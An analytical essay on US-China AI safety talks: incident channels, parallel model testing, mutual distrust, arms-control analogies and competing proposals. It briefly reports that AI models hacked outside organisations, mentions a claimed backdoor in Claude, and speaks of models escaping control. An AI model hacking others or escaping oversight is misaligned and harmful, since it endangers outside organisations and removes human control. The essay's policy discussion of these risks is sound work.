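Governments cannot offer each other models that belong to companies. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

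American law also makes it harder to work with some Chinese experts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is one of the few Chinese institutions that Asia Society credits with building real skill in evaluation. Since 2025 it has been on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. American officials could talk to its scientists, but sending them unpublished testing software might require a licence.

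China may find it easier than the United States to obtain information from its own companies, since they have to register and test their models, as Sheehan notes. If the two governments promised to exchange test results, Beijing could order its developers to supply them, while Washington might have to ask American developers to share theirs. American law is changing slowly. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028, and the auditors' findings could eventually give American officials more to share.

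Some American officials would rather leave the work to companies. Before the September talks, the United States suggested asking American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and exchange information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center considers this inadequate after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations. Companies would be useful in a warning system because they often notice incidents first, but they have the most to lose from reporting them.

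Kimmel proposes that the American government invite public comments on AI, as it did on a new US-China trade board after the May summit. This would be an easy way to involve companies and scientists without giving them control. The government might ask, for instance, which safety measures work badly unless China also adopts them.

### Talks that stop and promises that fail

In 2022, China suspended climate, military and law-enforcement talks with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A tariff dispute could similarly halt the AI dialogue, which China's commerce ministry treats as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

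Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both benefit from it. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers discuss how to avoid accidents between ships and aircraft. But China cancelled those meetings too in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. A narrow dialogue can therefore recover from a suspension, but that is less reassuring for AI because several generations of models could appear in 20 months. It would be sensible to keep the incident channel separate from the dialogue, so that duty officers could still exchange warnings while diplomats were not meeting.

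Other agreements have survived on paper but had little effect. During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, advises the United States to talk with China but sign nothing, citing two older treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other countries had spent years designing their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.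 R Street thinks AI would be harder to police than battleships, because nothing about a model is as easy to measure as tonnage and a research programme that breaks the rules can look just like one that obeys them.

The objection that China might not comply is serious for limits on AI, but weaker for warnings and tests. If the United States stopped building something and China did not, China would gain an advantage. If China ignored an incident channel, the United States would still lack the warnings it lacks now. R Street itself praises the Cold War hotline and supports setting up channels for managing a crisis.

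The 2015 problem remains for incident warnings, because a government that reports an accident is making a claim about its own intentions. Parallel testing depends less on good faith, since each side can repeat the other's tests of an open-weight model, but the two governments agreed to the incident channel first.

### Suspicion on both sides

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, says the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Four people who attended the Geneva talks recalled that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

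Many Americans suspect a trap too. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that a dialogue would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, since a dialogue gives them something to put in a summit communiqué and makes each look responsible. In the first few months, stalling is hard to tell apart from careful preparation.

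Chinese critics ask why they should accept rules that American companies break. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that the United States must first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". The Center for American Progress replies that the United States already does much of this, because American officials have delayed or restricted several American models while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone. The distrust extends to ordinary software. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

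An argument that wins support for talks in one capital can cause alarm in the other. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials say a dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials might describe the same benefit as spying. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it, but Asia Society warns that in Washington this sounds like a demand for American technology.

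Some evidence suggests that China's interest in safety is real. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. The Center for American Progress points out that an AI system causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It thinks the party probably worries more about a reckless American developer than about Chinese developers, which the party believes it can control. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want American incident reports.

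The suspicion about chips is the hardest to dispel because China does want them. Some experts think a safety dialogue requires looser export controls and others think it requires tighter ones, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. But MacCarthy and Schonander, Sheehan, Singer and McGuire all reject trading chips for safety promises. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. Sheehan would have the United States walk away if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips.

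The two sides may also agree on words but mean different things by them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in several senses. The CCTV post called for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress would start from that distinction, but the distinction is hard to apply to a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, because such a model is both a security threat and a commercial success. Godek and Elmgren make shared definitions the first of four tasks for their proposed dialogue, ahead of routine information sharing, incident notification and reviews.

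### How much to attempt

Opinion in the United States does not follow party lines. Semafor quotes James Lankford, a Republican senator, as favouring talks and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, as being open to them. The America First Policy Institute, the pro-Trump think tank that published *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, also backs bringing China into talks.

Supporters of talks disagree about where they should lead. Some want only conversation. Others, such as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), describe how exchanges of information might lead to a worldwide halt, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

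| Who | What should come first | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Nothing for now | Possibly a channel, if China proves trustworthy |
| R Street Institute | Dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms | No binding limits |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular exchanges between technical experts, without bargaining | Perhaps red lines, once some trust exists |
| Sheehan | Some sharing of threats and testing methods | Binding agreements, as a bonus |
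| Triolo | A crisis mechanism with agreed red lines | No arms-control deal |
| McGuire | A narrow dialogue and much tighter chip controls | Limits on both countries' AI, once the American lead has grown |
| Center for American Progress | A "red phone" and four other deliverables | Slower development of frontier AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Declarations, secure lines and confidential disclosures | A verified halt |

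MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. Each government already wanted humans to control nuclear decisions, so neither gave anything up, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is based on the same idea, that each country should reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

Triolo wants more specific red lines, covering cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next phase. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an incident channel needs a threshold for warnings, and to set one, governments must agree which events are unacceptable enough to report.

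Experts at a Brookings Institution event in October mostly favoured starting small, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said, "The short answer is no." He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the necessary data. Chan's proposal is probably the least demanding of all, but it would be useful mainly as practice, since it would give each side little that it could not read in the news.

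McGuire wants limits on AI, but only after the United States has a longer lead over China. In May he estimated that China was about eight months behind and argued that it would accept no real constraint while it could hope to catch up. He thinks tighter chip controls could extend the US lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and would comply because more advanced American models could help detect cheating.

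McGuire's own evidence suggests that this might not work. He notes that Chinese military strategists think Soviet arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, so they might regard a deal made from weakness as the same mistake. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. The American lead in AI could also be hard to widen. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May.

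The Center for American Progress published its list of five deliverables before the September summit:

1. a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
2. a definition of the threats that would justify slowing development
3. a working group, with a date for its next meeting, on how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace
4. a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
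5. a joint statement by the two presidents about the risk of losing control of AI

The summit produced an agreement to set up the first item and a month for the next round of general talks, but none of the other items. The fourth item is unusual because it could help even if only one country complied. If American developers published better ways of controlling models, Chinese developers might build those methods into open-weight models that people use everywhere. But some of the methods would also make the models more capable.

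The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. That first threshold is a hundredth of the level at which governments in 2024 were starting to consider extra scrutiny. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An appendix describes a possible route in six stages. In the first two, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, open secure lines, give notice of major training runs, and tell each other every year what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are. Negotiated limits would come in the third stage.

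Scher and colleagues call this route hypothetical and do not recommend it over others. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Its early stages would demand far more than the incident channel the two governments have accepted, because a government that lists its data centres also shows the other side what it could target.

### Proposals from Chinese scholars

Xiao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the obstacles are more political than technical. She proposes that agencies name emergency contact points before attempting a full crisis mechanism, and that a joint technical working group meet regularly to compare evaluation methods and incident reporting. For cyberattacks, she suggests voluntary "negative lists" of things neither side should do with AI.

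Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. The United States tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so her advice had little effect. She worries that individual scientists may stay away if attending a meeting could make later travel or academic work harder. Holding meetings in third countries would be an easy way to reduce this problem.

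Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming practices, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or the movement of researchers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would build on the nuclear statement by adding detailed controls and inviting Britain, France and Russia to join. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises both sets of proposals and notes that they are not government policy.

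The Center for American Progress quotes another Chinese proposal, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. If it reflects official thinking, Beijing may be more open to joint testing than the September texts suggest. American officials could find out easily by proposing one parallel test of an open-weight model.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

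The usual argument for starting small is that modest agreements build trust for larger ones. The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 may be weak evidence for this, even though the two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests later that summer. McGuire points out that both agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The crisis may have led to both, in which case the hotline did little to bring about the treaty.

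The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is better evidence because weapons scientists who worked together kept cooperating for decades, but their leaders already wanted an agreement. The Geneva talks between the United States and China are less encouraging. They took place six months before the statement on nuclear weapons, and then the channel lapsed.

Small steps seem to produce shared definitions, tested methods and people who know each other. A larger agreement would need all of these, but they do not make a government want one. McGuire accepts that a dialogue could lay the foundation for later negotiations but doubts it would change Beijing's priorities. R Street fears that talks will gradually lead to binding limits, and the route Scher and colleagues describe depends on something like that happening. Little since 2024 suggests that talks lead to such limits on their own.

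Small steps could also replace larger ones. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warned that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder", when both governments and the AI industry chose "ceremony over action". But the modest agreements could have displaced a better one only if a better one was available, and a slowdown was not on offer. Bessent, who led the American delegation, said publicly on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

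The danger is that small steps reduce the pressure for larger ones. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter urging the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. A president who can point to an incident channel between governments may find such a letter easier to ignore. Setting a public date for the channel's first test message would help, because everyone could then see whether the governments had built it.

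### Whether there is enough time

In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts that AI would automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. The start of that range is little more than a year away, and some forecasters expect this automation sooner. The Center for American Progress notes that one leading developer says the process has already begun. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, governments will have less time to test each model and to react when one escapes.

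Diplomacy has usually been slower than these steps require. Asia Society expects the United States and China to need at least one or two years to put together workable arrangements. American and Soviet scientists first jointly measured a nuclear explosion two years after their first technical meeting in Geneva, and their governments took nearly two more years to sign new rules. At the same speed, an American and Chinese effort that began today would produce its first joint result in late 2028.

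Some steps could be much faster. Two governments that wanted an incident channel could name duty officers and agree on a message format within weeks. Joint tests need more preparation. The American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 quickly, but they had already worked together for more than two years. American and Chinese testers could start learning each other's methods now on an older open-weight model, because the results would not embarrass anyone.

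Short timelines are a reason to start several steps at once instead of waiting for each to build enough trust for the next. They also make verification research more urgent. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could not quickly agree on limits if nobody had worked out how to check compliance.
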